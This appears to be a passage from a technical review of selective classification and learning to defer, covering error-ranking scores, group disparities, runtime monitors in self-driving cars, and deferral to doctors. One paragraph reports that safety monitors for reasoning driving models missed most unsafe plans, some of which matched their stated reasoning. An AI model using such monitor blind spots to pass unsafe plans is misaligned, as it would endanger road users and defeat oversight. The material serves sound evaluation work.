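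The improvement persisted under distribution shift. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified 80.8% of ordinary photographs and 58.9% of photographs at the second of five corruption levels. The table shows how many deferrals are needed per 1,000 corrupted photographs to bring accuracy among the accepted answers back to 80.8%.

| Score | Accepted | Accepted errors | Right answers deferred |
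|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 523 | 100 | 166 |
| Normalized logits | 586 | 112 | 115 |

Cattelan and Silva tuned p only on ordinary photographs, but the coverages again come from thresholds fitted to the corrupted ones. A person would still have to review over 40% of the photographs.

On a newly collected ImageNet test set, every network was worse at ranking its errors than on the original set, by about as much as its lower accuracy would predict. That pattern isn't a reliable guide for medical use, because deferral lowered the AUROC of Srivastava and colleagues' retinal model even though it was fairly accurate on the Indian photographs.

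### Comparing right answers with wrong ones

A score can also use examples of the classifier's past mistakes. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of 1933 about choosing between two explanations of an observation. Here the explanations are that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the density of input x among the cases it gets right and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. The lemma says that the best score is the *likelihood ratio*

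s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

Among all rules that defer the same share of right answers, the one that defers the inputs with the lowest ratio of right to wrong answers accepts the fewest wrong answers. For example, suppose one region of inputs holds 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and another holds 40 right and 20 wrong. Deferring either region sends 40 right answers to review, but deferring the second, which has the lower ratio, catches 20 errors instead of 10.

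If the classifier's overall accuracy is π, Bayes' rule gives the probability η(x) that its answer for x is right as πs/(πs + 1 − π). This probability rises with s, so the ratio s puts cases in the same order as η(x). The lemma doesn't improve on the ideal order described earlier, but it suggests a way to approximate it.

Heng and Soh sort the labelled training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For a new image, they find the distance u in feature space to its k-th nearest neighbour among the right ones, and the distance v to its k-th nearest among the wrong ones. Where images are dense, the neighbours are close. In d dimensions, density is roughly proportional to one over the distance to the power d, so the ratio is proportional to (v/u)^d, and the score

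log v − log u

puts images in the same order. With u = 2 and v = 3, it is 0.41, and with the distances swapped it is −0.41. In practice, they average the log-distances over the nearest 25 to 50 neighbours. A second version fits Gaussian clouds to the right and wrong images and compares the distances to those.

The first test used a version of CLIP, a network that was trained on captioned pictures and can classify images from class names alone. The table gives the area under the risk–coverage curve as an average selective risk. Each shifted set also includes ordinary photographs. The last column shows the results when the neighbour score is added to the logit margin.

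| Test images | Highest probability | Logit margin | Neighbour ratio | Ratio and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 9.1% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| With sketches | 12.3% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| With ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 8.9% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| With corruptions | 15.1% | 12.6% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Average of seven test sets | 8.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

An ordinary nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the classifier's past mistakes, averaged 9.8%. Comparing examples the classifier got right with those it got wrong therefore helped a lot, but by itself it did slightly worse than the margin, which takes almost no computation.

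For CLIP, the combined score reduced the margin's average risk by 18% on ordinary photographs and 10% with corruptions, so its benefit is not specific to shift. For EVA, combining the Gaussian version with the margin reduced the risk by 3% and 7%, respectively. Choosing the better classifier mattered more. On the four test sets that Heng and Soh used for both networks, the best score had an average risk of 3.9% with EVA and 6.4% with CLIP.

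The lemma holds under any shift if p_c and p_w describe the images at deployment. Heng and Soh estimate both from training images, so the score has no guarantee if a new camera produces errors in a part of feature space where the classifier used to be right. The score also needs labels. With about one labelled image per class, the combination did no better than the margin alone, and getting most of the gain required a tenth of the training set.

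### Better on average, worse for one group

A low risk–coverage curve for a whole population can hide a group for which deferral lowers accuracy. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, measured accuracy by group on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Average accuracy rose with deferral on all five, but on CelebA, where the task is to recognize hair colour in portraits, accuracy in the worst group fell as the classifier deferred more. On a dataset of sentence pairs, when the classifier deferred on half the pairs, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75%, while accuracy in the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%.

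Their explanation uses a signed confidence, which they call the margin. It equals the confidence score when the answer is right and the negative of that score when the answer is wrong. With a threshold τ, the classifier accepts answers with margins above τ, which are correct, and answers with margins below −τ, which are incorrect.

A hypothetical population has 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. Signed confidence is Gaussian in both groups, with a mean of 2 in A and −0.5 in B and a standard deviation of 1 in each.

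| Threshold τ | Coverage | Accuracy, everyone | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Share of B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 91.0% | 97.7% | 30.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 96.0% | 99.8% | 17.8% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 8.5% | 7% |

Under a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation 1, there are e^(2μc) right answers for every wrong one at confidence c. Confident answers are therefore more reliable than doubtful ones if μ is positive, and less reliable if μ is negative. In group B, there are about seven wrong answers for each right one at a confidence of 2.

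Jones and colleagues prove this for a wider family of distributions, those that are symmetric and have a cumulative distribution function whose logarithm is concave below the mean. Gaussian and uniform distributions meet both conditions. For this family, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts at 50% or more, and falls steadily otherwise. But if a group has a long tail of confident errors, its accuracy can start above 50%, rise, and then fall.

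Deferral reduces the number of wrong answers in group B from 69 to 31 at τ = 1, because most of the group goes to a human. But group B, a tenth of the population, still accounts for 31 of the 32 remaining errors. If it grew to half of the population, accuracy at the same threshold would drop from 96% to about 75%, even with no change within either group.

In the X-ray dataset, the task was to find fluid around the lungs, and many patients with fluid already had a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube. Classifiers performed worst on patients who had fluid but no tube or other device, and these patients may still be undiagnosed.

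Jones and colleagues also trained networks to minimize the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The groups then had similar accuracy before any deferral, and deferral improved accuracy on the worst group in all five datasets. This training method requires group labels, which a hospital may not have for features like chest tubes.

### When nobody has time to decide

An ecologist can review a deferred wildlife picture a week later, but a car keeps moving while a person responds. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a simulated drive in which a parked ambulance partly hides a stop sign in bad weather. About 26 metres away, an ensemble's average probability for the sign was still negligible. A car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. That leaves about 7 metres,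 or half a second, which is too little time for a passenger to look up and take control.

The missed stop sign also differs from a doubtful photograph because the detector has no prediction to send for review. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and the usual threshold deletes the boxes with low scores. The planning software then treats the road there as empty. Raising the threshold can therefore hide more pedestrians, whereas with a medical classifier it sends more cases to a doctor. To abstain, a vehicle needs a separate check on whether the detector's output for the whole scene is reliable.

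Such a check is called a *runtime monitor*, and abstaining triggers a fallback action. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a vehicle that switches from its neural networks to a simpler perception system without AI when a monitor detects a scene unlike those covered in development. The vehicle also records the scene for later training. This monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs, so it could miss errors the networks make on familiar scenes.

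*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) describes a system that monitors the driver instead of the road. A learned gate accepts or rejects a fast model's answer based on confidence, margin, disagreement between sensors and signal quality. When the gate abstains, the system can trigger a safety intervention, because missing a high-risk driver state can do more harm than intervening needlessly.

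Chow's rule still applies, but the penalty for abstaining now changes from moment to moment. Suppose a perception error has a penalty of 1, while slowing down has a penalty of 0.01 on an empty street and 0.20 on a motorway with a lorry close behind. If the system's best answer has a 95% chance of being right, acting on it has an expected penalty of 0.05, so the system should slow down on the street and carry on along the motorway. To set the penalty for slowing down, the system also has to detect the lorry, possibly with the same cameras whose output it has just judged unreliable.

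Braking is often a driving system's last resort. *AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each recovery manoeuvre before carrying it out and brakes when none passes. According to its description, braking has less assurance than a verified manoeuvre. Standing still can also be dangerous. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports on Teslas that stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the report is not evidence that a monitor caused the stops.

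Some systems try to keep driving safely instead of stopping. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adjusts the steering to allow for likely perception errors and measures how much extra time this adds to finishing a track. The steering was usually close to what perfect perception would have produced, though the system could not finish every scenario safely.

### How well do the monitors work?

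*Beyond Confidence* (2025) found that classifiers abstained more often when their inputs were degraded. On camera images, simulated fog raised the abstention rate from 26% to 51%, and motion blur raised it from 27% to 58%. For LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, heavy rain raised it to 46%. But the "camera" images came from CIFAR-100 and the "LiDAR" data from ModelNet40, a collection of 3D models of single objects, so neither dataset represents driving scenes. A higher abstention rate also doesn't show that the system abstained on the inputs it would have misclassified.

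The evidence from actual driving plans is less encouraging. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors for driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. On a set of 9 unsafe and 91 safe plans, existing safety monitors flagged 0 to 4 of the unsafe ones. Monitors that used a language model to compare the written reasoning with the planned path did better on unsafe plans where the two disagreed. On a harder set of 15 unsafe plans, they flagged 7 to 10. But false alarms were common, and some unsafe plans matched their reasoning perfectly.

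False alarms matter more in a car than in a clinic because decisions come faster. If a monitor checks ten plans a second and wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises about six false alarms a minute. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore evaluates a monitor both by the safety it adds and by how often it makes the perception system unavailable unnecessarily. Requiring five flags in a row would remove many false alarms, but it would take half a second, which is all the time the car had at the stop sign.

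Deferring to the driver has already failed on public roads. Tesla's Full Self-Driving relies on cameras, and a monitor is supposed to warn the driver when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, the US road-safety regulator is examining nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor missed the poor visibility or warned the driver too late. An updated monitor would have affected only three of the nine. Crash reports can't show how often the warnings worked, but they do show that a warning can come too late for the driver to act. A count of correct deferrals would miss this failure because it would treat a warning just before impact as a success.

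### From photographs to field cameras and vehicles

The methods for ranking errors are fairly easy to reuse. The logit margin and the normalized score need only a network's outputs, and a few hundred labelled images can be used to test whether they rank errors better than the highest probability does. The result in one setting doesn't carry over to others, since the margin helped greatly on EVA, made no real difference on the wildlife cameras and did worse on VGG16.

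Deferral thresholds are harder to transfer to new conditions in driving than in wildlife monitoring. A wildlife team can label 300 accepted pictures from a new camera before it trusts the classifier there, although a burst of ten pictures of the same deer counts as little more than one. A car may record 30 frames a second, so 300 frames without an error may cover only ten seconds of one foggy drive. If each drive counts as one independent test, 30 foggy drives without an error show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 10% of such drives contain an error.

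A developer could choose a separate threshold for each kind of weather. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which concerns LiDAR detectors, notes that a guarantee for each subset of the data becomes uninformative when the subset is small. Rare weather would have this problem because data on it are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two methods for controlling risk under shift or within groups, and finds that nobody has applied either to an object detector's confidence threshold in bad weather. The car would also have to recognize fog in time to use the threshold chosen for it.

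## Does sending a case to a human lead to a better decision?

A confidence threshold does not account for the skill of the person who reviews the deferred case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) illustrate the problem with a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer, that defers melanomas without pigment because it is unreliable on them. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing this type, the classifier's uncertain answer would have been better. Madras et al. propose learning to defer, described earlier for several experts, to account for the skill of both the classifier and the human. They also prove that if the human's expected loss is the same on every case, learning to defer reduces to the older problem with a fixed penalty per deferral, as in Chow's rule.

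### Comparing the classifier with the human

If all errors are equally costly and human review is free, the best rule is to defer when the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about this case:

max p(k | x) ≤ P(human is right | x).

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that no other rule makes fewer errors on average. The table compares this rule with a confidence threshold of 0.90 in two invented cases.

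| | Chance that the classifier is right | Chance that the human is right | Threshold of 0.90 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.70 | 0.60 | defer | answer |
| Case B | 0.92 | 0.98 | answer | defer |

The threshold leads to 40 errors instead of 30 on 100 cases like A, and 8 instead of 2 on 100 cases like B. Moving the threshold can't fix both, because the classifier should answer A and defer B but is less confident about A.

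Review usually has a cost. If reviewing one case costs as much as c₀ errors, the system should defer only when the classifier's chance of error exceeds the human's by more than c₀. Deferring B is therefore worthwhile only if c₀ is less than 0.06.

When the two kinds of error have different costs, a fallible reader can change the rule a great deal. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the expected cost of the reader's own mistakes to the price of the review. Take the costs used earlier for retinal photographs: 20 for a missed disease, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral. Suppose the reader is right 90% of the time, on diseased and healthy eyes alike. If p is the probability of disease, the expected cost of deferring is

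0.5 + 0.1 · [20p + (1 − p)] = 0.6 + 1.9p.

The system should therefore defer only when p is between about 0.033 and 0.14, a narrower range than the earlier 0.025 to 0.5. At p = 0.30, answering "diseased" costs 0.70 and deferring costs 1.17, because the reader would miss one diseased eye in ten.

### Learning from the human's decisions

To learn such a rule, a system needs training images with both the correct label and a human's decision. Training minimizes a *surrogate loss*, a smoother substitute for the number of errors, because the number of errors changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow.

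Mozannar and Sontag give the network an extra output for "defer" beside its K class outputs. If q is the softmax over all K + 1 outputs and y is the correct label, the loss for one image is

−log q_y − [human is right] · log q_defer,

where the bracket is 1 if the human labelled that image correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the network for the correct label. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on images the human got right.

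With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, each class output becomes p(k | x)/(1 + h) and the deferral output becomes h/(1 + h), where h is the human's chance of being right. In case A, with two classes, the three outputs are 0.70/1.60, 0.30/1.60 and 0.60/1.60, or about 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38. The largest belongs to a class, so the system answers. In case B, they are about 0.46, 0.04 and 0.49, so it defers. This loss is called *consistent* because its ideal solution matches the best rule.

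Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can help when the classifier is too simple to learn everything. In an invented example of a situation Mozannar and Sontag describe, 600 of 1,000 eyes belong to group A and 400 to group B, and the classifier can learn only one group well. The doctor is right on all of group A and 70% of group B. Trained alone, the classifier fits the larger group and gets 95% of A and 60% of B right. The doctor does better on both groups, so every eye goes to the doctor, who makes 120 errors. Trained with the doctor's decisions, the classifier can fit group B instead and get 95% of it right. The doctor then reads only group A, and the total falls to 20 errors.

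The deferral output is a poor estimate of the human's skill. Solving q = h/(1 + h) for h, the chance that the human is right, gives h = q/(1 − q). If an imperfectly trained network outputs q = 0.6 for "defer", then h is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. Verma and Nalisnick point out in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) that these outputs need not give valid probabilities. They instead train a separate yes-or-no output for whether the human will be right, which can't exceed 1.

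### Why the best pair of rules is hard to find

Consistency guarantees little when the model is simple. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) study the case where the classifier and the deferral rule are both linear, meaning that each divides the inputs with one flat boundary. They prove that, assuming the standard conjecture NP ≠ RP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate clearly below 50%, even if some linear pair makes no errors. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a linear classifier that makes no errors if one exists.

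The difficulty appears, for example, when the human always answers "healthy". The system then answers "diseased" only where the classifier does and the deferral rule keeps the case. That region is the overlap of two half-spaces, and such overlaps are known to be hard to learn from examples.

The hardness result concerns the worst case. For moderately sized datasets, Mozannar and colleagues use integer programming, with two yes-or-no variables per training image, to find the pair with the fewest training errors. For larger datasets, they propose a surrogate loss that is minimized by an error-free pair if the chosen family contains one. Training may still fail to reach that minimum, since the hardness result applies to any efficient method.

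Earlier surrogate losses, including Mozannar and Sontag's, lack this property and failed on a synthetic problem that had an error-free linear solution. Mao notes that Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their new loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) presents losses with both properties.

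### Adding deferral to an existing classifier

A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't retrain it. A *post-hoc* method leaves the classifier unchanged and only learns when to defer to the doctor. The simplest version trains a second model to predict the doctor's chance of error and compares it with the classifier's. The drawback is that the classifier can't learn to specialize in cases the doctor finds hard.

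Joint training has its own weakness when review costs something. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a fixed fee c₀ makes Mozannar and Sontag's loss spread probability over wrong labels. Suppose the human gets an image wrong and its true class is certain. With L classes, the ideal output for that class under their version of the loss is

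(1 + c₀)/(1 + L·c₀),

and c₀/(1 + L·c₀) for every other class. With 100 classes and a fee of 0.1, these are 0.10 and 0.009. The correct class still wins, but by so little that a network trained on limited data can easily confuse it with another. With two classes, the values are 0.92 and 0.08, so a screening task would suffer much less.

Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the problem by training the classifier without the fee. One of their methods estimates the classifier's and the reviewer's chances of error once and adds the fee afterwards, so a clinic can change the fee without retraining. Another freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral output with the fee included.

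Post-hoc learned deferral doesn't always beat deferring on confidence alone. Yu and colleagues tested it on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. The penalty for missing a warm day was 100 times the penalty for a review. Chow's rule, which uses only confidence, had an average penalty of 0.416 per day, compared with 0.596 for a cost-sensitive threshold with no review. Two post-hoc versions of learned deferral averaged 1.048 and 1.310, both worse than no review. They learned from only 707 days with simulated expert decisions, so the result may reflect a shortage of data more than a flaw in the idea. But few hospitals have large sets of images with both a reliable label and an independent reader's decision.

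### The glaucoma comparison

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) compared learned deferral with uncertainty scores in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*. They used 101,442 fundus photographs, about 3% of which show glaucoma, and held out 10% of the full set for testing. All seven methods used a ResNet50 network.

One of the two learned methods trains the classifier and the deferral output together. The other first trains an ensemble, then trains a small network that uses the ensemble's outputs to either assign a label or defer. Four of the five uncertainty methods produce ten predictions for each photograph and measure how much the predictions vary. These four methods are an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network that learns a distribution for each weight, and SWAG, which draws weights from a distribution fitted to the last stages of training.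 The fifth uses the softmax output of a single network.

The table shows performance without deferral.

| Method | AUROC | Healthy eyes labelled correctly | Glaucoma labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.852 | 97.6% | 49.4% |
| Softmax | 0.810 | 93.8% | 53.2% |
| SWAG | 0.838 | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| Bayesian network | 0.799 | 95.8% | 39.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.827 | 88.5% | 64.6% |
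| Learned, trained together | 0.836 | 85.0% | 64.3% |
| Learned, two stages | 0.818 | 98.1% | 44.2% |

Wundram and Baumgartner then measured balanced accuracy, the average of the last two columns, on the photographs each method kept. It rose with the deferral rate for softmax, SWAG and the Bayesian network, and fell steadily for Monte Carlo dropout. Both learned methods deferred errors at first, but one got worse beyond a deferral rate of about 15% and the other beyond about 40%.

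The learned methods were also hard to control. Each deferral rate required training a separate model, and a slight change in the cost setting could change the rate greatly. Thresholds on the uncertainty scores were easier to control, but the Bayesian network's scores were so small that useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

The two-stage method had learned a shortcut, deferring mostly photographs with glaucoma whether or not it would have labelled them correctly. Balanced accuracy makes this look worse than it may be for patients. Suppose a model detects glaucoma in 130 of 300 eyes that have it, then defers 100 of those 130 and 50 of the 170 it missed. It detects glaucoma in only 30 of the 150 eyes it keeps, so its accuracy on glaucoma drops from 43% to 20%. But the number of missed eyes falls from 170 to 120, and a doctor sees the 150 deferred eyes. The model's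 selection is still poor, since deferring 150 eyes at random would have left about 85 missed.

Wundram and Baumgartner added five levels of noise and five levels of blur to simulate a distribution shift. Blur had little effect on most methods. With moderate noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still improved as they deferred more cases. The two-stage method got worse at every deferral rate. For the jointly trained method, a change in the cost setting that should have increased deferrals sometimes reduced them.

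They also tested the methods on photographs from Chákṣu, a separate collection taken with a camera that was not used for the training data. None of the seven methods classified these photographs well enough to make a test of deferral meaningful. The evidence that uncertainty scores work better under shift therefore comes only from tests with artificial noise and blur on one dataset.

The comparison also leaves the central idea of learning to defer untested, because neither learned method received any human decisions. The two-stage loss has the same form as Mozannar and Sontag's, with a constant β in place of the bracket for whether the human was right. Substituting β into the ideal outputs given above gives the best solution, which is to defer when the highest class probability is below β. This is a confidence threshold, so the two-stage method and the softmax score both approximate the same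 rule, but the two-stage method did so less reliably. With two classes, the ideal rule never defers when β is below 0.5 and always defers when β is 1, which may partly explain why small changes in the setting mattered so much.

### Evidence from doctors' decisions

Testing whether doctors improve the result requires their actual answers. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) used a diabetic retinopathy test set in which several doctors had independently graded each photograph. The researchers simulated deferral afterwards. Per 1,000 photographs, doctors alone made about 55 errors and the algorithm alone about 40. Dividing the photographs between them reduced the total to about 35.

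The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the photographs, so a doctor's review couldn't have improved those decisions. If the algorithm handles them alone, the same number of doctor-hours gives each remaining photograph about 1.7 times as many readings. Extra readings help if the doctors make different mistakes. Three doctors who each err independently 10% of the time would have a majority error rate of 2.8%, but if they all misread the same photographs, the rate would stay at 10%. The reduction to 35 errors includes the benefit of extra readings as well as the effect of choosing the better decision-maker for each case.

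Raghu and colleagues also tried many ways of dividing the work and reported the best result, which makes triage look somewhat better. The doctors had already graded the cases, so the results don't include any effect of getting tired, seeing the model's answer or learning that a case was deferred.

CoDoC, developed by Dvijotham and co-authors, also adds deferral to an existing medical model. According to Wundram and Baumgartner, it tunes a range of the model's confidence scores, and cases that score within that range go to a clinician. The ends of the range resemble the two thresholds needed when some errors are worse than others.

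Large studies in working clinics have often not tested what happens when a model decides the confident cases alone. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, a model's estimate of cancer risk determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists could use software that marked some mammograms as normal and warned them if they were about to call a suspicious one normal. Radiologists read every mammogram in both studies.

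Triage by risk and deferral by confidence can treat the same image in opposite ways. If a model is 99% sure that a mammogram shows cancer, triage by risk sends the image for more human reading, while selective classification accepts the model's prediction without a human reading the image. A gain in cancer detection from triage by risk is therefore weak evidence for deferral by confidence.

### How good must the reviewer be?

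Deferring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often on those cases than the classifier would have been. Yu and colleagues prove this, and it holds because decisions on the other cases don't change. In the river example, the reviewer had to be right on about 93% of the deferred cases to break even, so one who was right on 90% would have lowered the system's accuracy.

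The break-even point is much lower when the score separates errors from correct predictions well. The next table applies the rule to the fundus photographs that Sourav and colleagues' classifier deferred at its home hospitals in Faridpur and in two outside collections. The last four columns give total errors per 1,000 photographs, and the last three of these assume hypothetical reviewers.

| Photographs | Classifier's accuracy on deferred cases | No deferral | Reviewer right on 70% | Reviewer right on 90% | Perfect reviewer |
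|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faridpur | 63% | 91 | 83 | 59 | 47 |
| JSIEC | 62% | 227 | 199 | 133 | 100 |
| RFMiD | 45% | 425 | 321 | 239 | 198 |

Human review helps most in absolute terms on the unfamiliar photographs, because the classifier did so poorly on the cases it deferred. But even a perfect reviewer can't correct the classifier's errors on the cases it didn't defer.

A doctor's overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases. Suppose a doctor is right on 98% of 900 easy photographs and 68% of 100 hard ones, which gives 95% overall. If the classifier defers the 100 hard ones and would have been right on 75 of them, deferral adds seven errors. A clinic relying on the 95% figure would have expected deferral to remove 20 errors. A clinic therefore has to measure a reviewer's accuracy on deferred cases, against labels from someone else. For chest X-rays, Mozannar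 and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a consensus of three or more radiologists and the decisions from another radiologist who took no part in the consensus.

### Should the reviewer see the classifier's answer?

A clinic could still show the doctor the classifier's best guess on a deferred case. *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar choice with 108 crowd workers, who decided whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On clear phrases, a simulated system always suggested the correct label. On ten ambiguous phrases, it gave one group correct suggestions, another group wrong suggestions, and the third group only a message that the software had not reached a decision.

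Workers labelled 76% of the ambiguous phrases correctly when they saw correct suggestions, 69% when they saw none and 42% when they saw wrong ones. The gap between 76% and 69% was not statistically significant, but the drop to 42% was. About half of the workers who saw suggestions said they had not been influenced by them.

These figures give a rough idea of when showing the answer would pay. If the system's suggestions on ambiguous phrases are right with probability s, and people respond to each suggestion as these groups did, their accuracy is

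42% + 34% · s.

This exceeds 69% only if s is above about 0.79. The classifier in the last table was right on 45% to 63% of the cases it deferred, so by this estimate its guesses would do more harm than good. The estimate comes from people without special training working on an unfamiliar task. Doctors might resist bad suggestions better, and people might trust a system less after seeing it make mistakes.

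The workers rated the abstaining system as no less competent or trustworthy than the others. The experiment had no group working without a system, so it can't show whether being told about an abstention changes how carefully people look. A doctor who knows that the classifier deferred a photograph may examine it longer, or may expect disease and raise more false alarms. To separate these effects, a clinic could mix some accepted photographs into the deferred ones without telling doctors which are which.

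### When there are more deferrals than readers

If a two-class classifier is calibrated and the reviewer is perfect, reviewing a case with disease probability p prevents min(p, 1 − p) errors on average. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses this to choose two thresholds for a fixed number of reviews. To maximize accuracy, it selects the cases with probabilities closest to 0.5 for review. In the paper's simulations, most scores are near 0 or 1, and extra reviews soon bring little benefit.

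Extra reviews can do harm when the reviewer is fallible. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time on every case, a review lowers the chance of error by min(p, 1 − p) − 0.10. This is 0.40 at p = 0.5, zero at 0.9 and −0.05 at 0.95. When all errors cost the same, this clinic should stop reviewing once it has covered the cases with p between 0.1 and 0.9, even if its reviewers have time left.

Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on audits of written patient records. Two of the systems, working alone, were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. To reach a target of 76% with human help, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. That is 96 more reviews per 1,000 audits, a difference that comparing their accuracy would not have revealed. The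 study comes from Scale AI, which sells AI services, and concerns text, but the same could happen with images.

Distribution shift makes planning harder because the deferral rate rises along with the error rate. Suppose a clinic takes 1,000 photographs a day and its readers can review 150. At the Faridpur deferral rate of 12%, the readers receive 120 cases a day and keep up. At the RFMiD rate of 41%, they receive 410 a day, and after five days 1,300 patients are waiting.

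Delays start well before the readers reach their limit of 150 cases a day. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random reading times, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(150 − d) days when d cases arrive per day. With an eight-hour day, that is about 16 minutes at 120 deferrals, 48 minutes at 140 and a full day at 149. An adversary can produce the same delays by causing deferrals.

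A clinic with a backlog can let patients wait, let the classifier answer some of the deferred cases, or ask its readers to work faster. Working faster may make them less accurate. If hurried or tired readers err on 20% of the 410 deferred photographs instead of 10%, they make 82 errors a day instead of 41. A deferral rule that uses the readers' normal accuracy would not account for the extra errors.

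Yu and colleagues applied their system to ten other river stations, where a check for unfamiliar inputs flagged every case. Sending every case to review had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if the reviewers made no mistakes and had time for all the cases.

### Why estimates of human skill can shift

Learning to defer relies on estimates of how likely the classifier and the human are to be right. Both are learned from past images, and distribution shift can invalidate either. If a new camera produces blurred pictures, for example, the doctor may find them harder to read too. Suppose the system estimates an accuracy of 0.90 for the doctor and 0.85 for the classifier, so it defers. If the doctor's true accuracy on the new pictures is 0.75 and the classifier's is still 0.85, deferring adds ten errors per 100 cases deferred.

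Doctors often know things that the classifier doesn't, such as a patient's symptoms or earlier scans. Mozannar and Sontag's system allows for this extra information, but it learns only how much the information helped in the past. If a doctor is right 95% of the time with the patient's history and 80% without it, and a new clinic sends only photographs, the system will still estimate 95% when the doctor's accuracy is now 80%. Checking the images can't detect this change if the photographs look the same as before.

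The staff can change as well. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since human errors have common patterns. But an average can hide differences between individuals. If one doctor is right on 95% of one type of case and another on 75%, their average is 85%. A classifier that is right on 80% should defer only to the first doctor, but the average would favor deferring to both. Measuring each doctor separately takes a lot of data. If a doctor is right on 24 of 30 deferred cases, the 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 61% to 92%.

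Deferral can change the reviewer's skill. A doctor who used to read every photograph now sees mostly doubtful ones, which may improve judgement on hard cases or weaken the sense of what a normal eye looks like. The clinic also stops recording human decisions on the cases that the classifier answers, so if the doctor becomes better than the classifier on some of those, the clinic will have no data to detect this. The random checks of accepted answers that help to find confident errors would also provide these missing human decisions.
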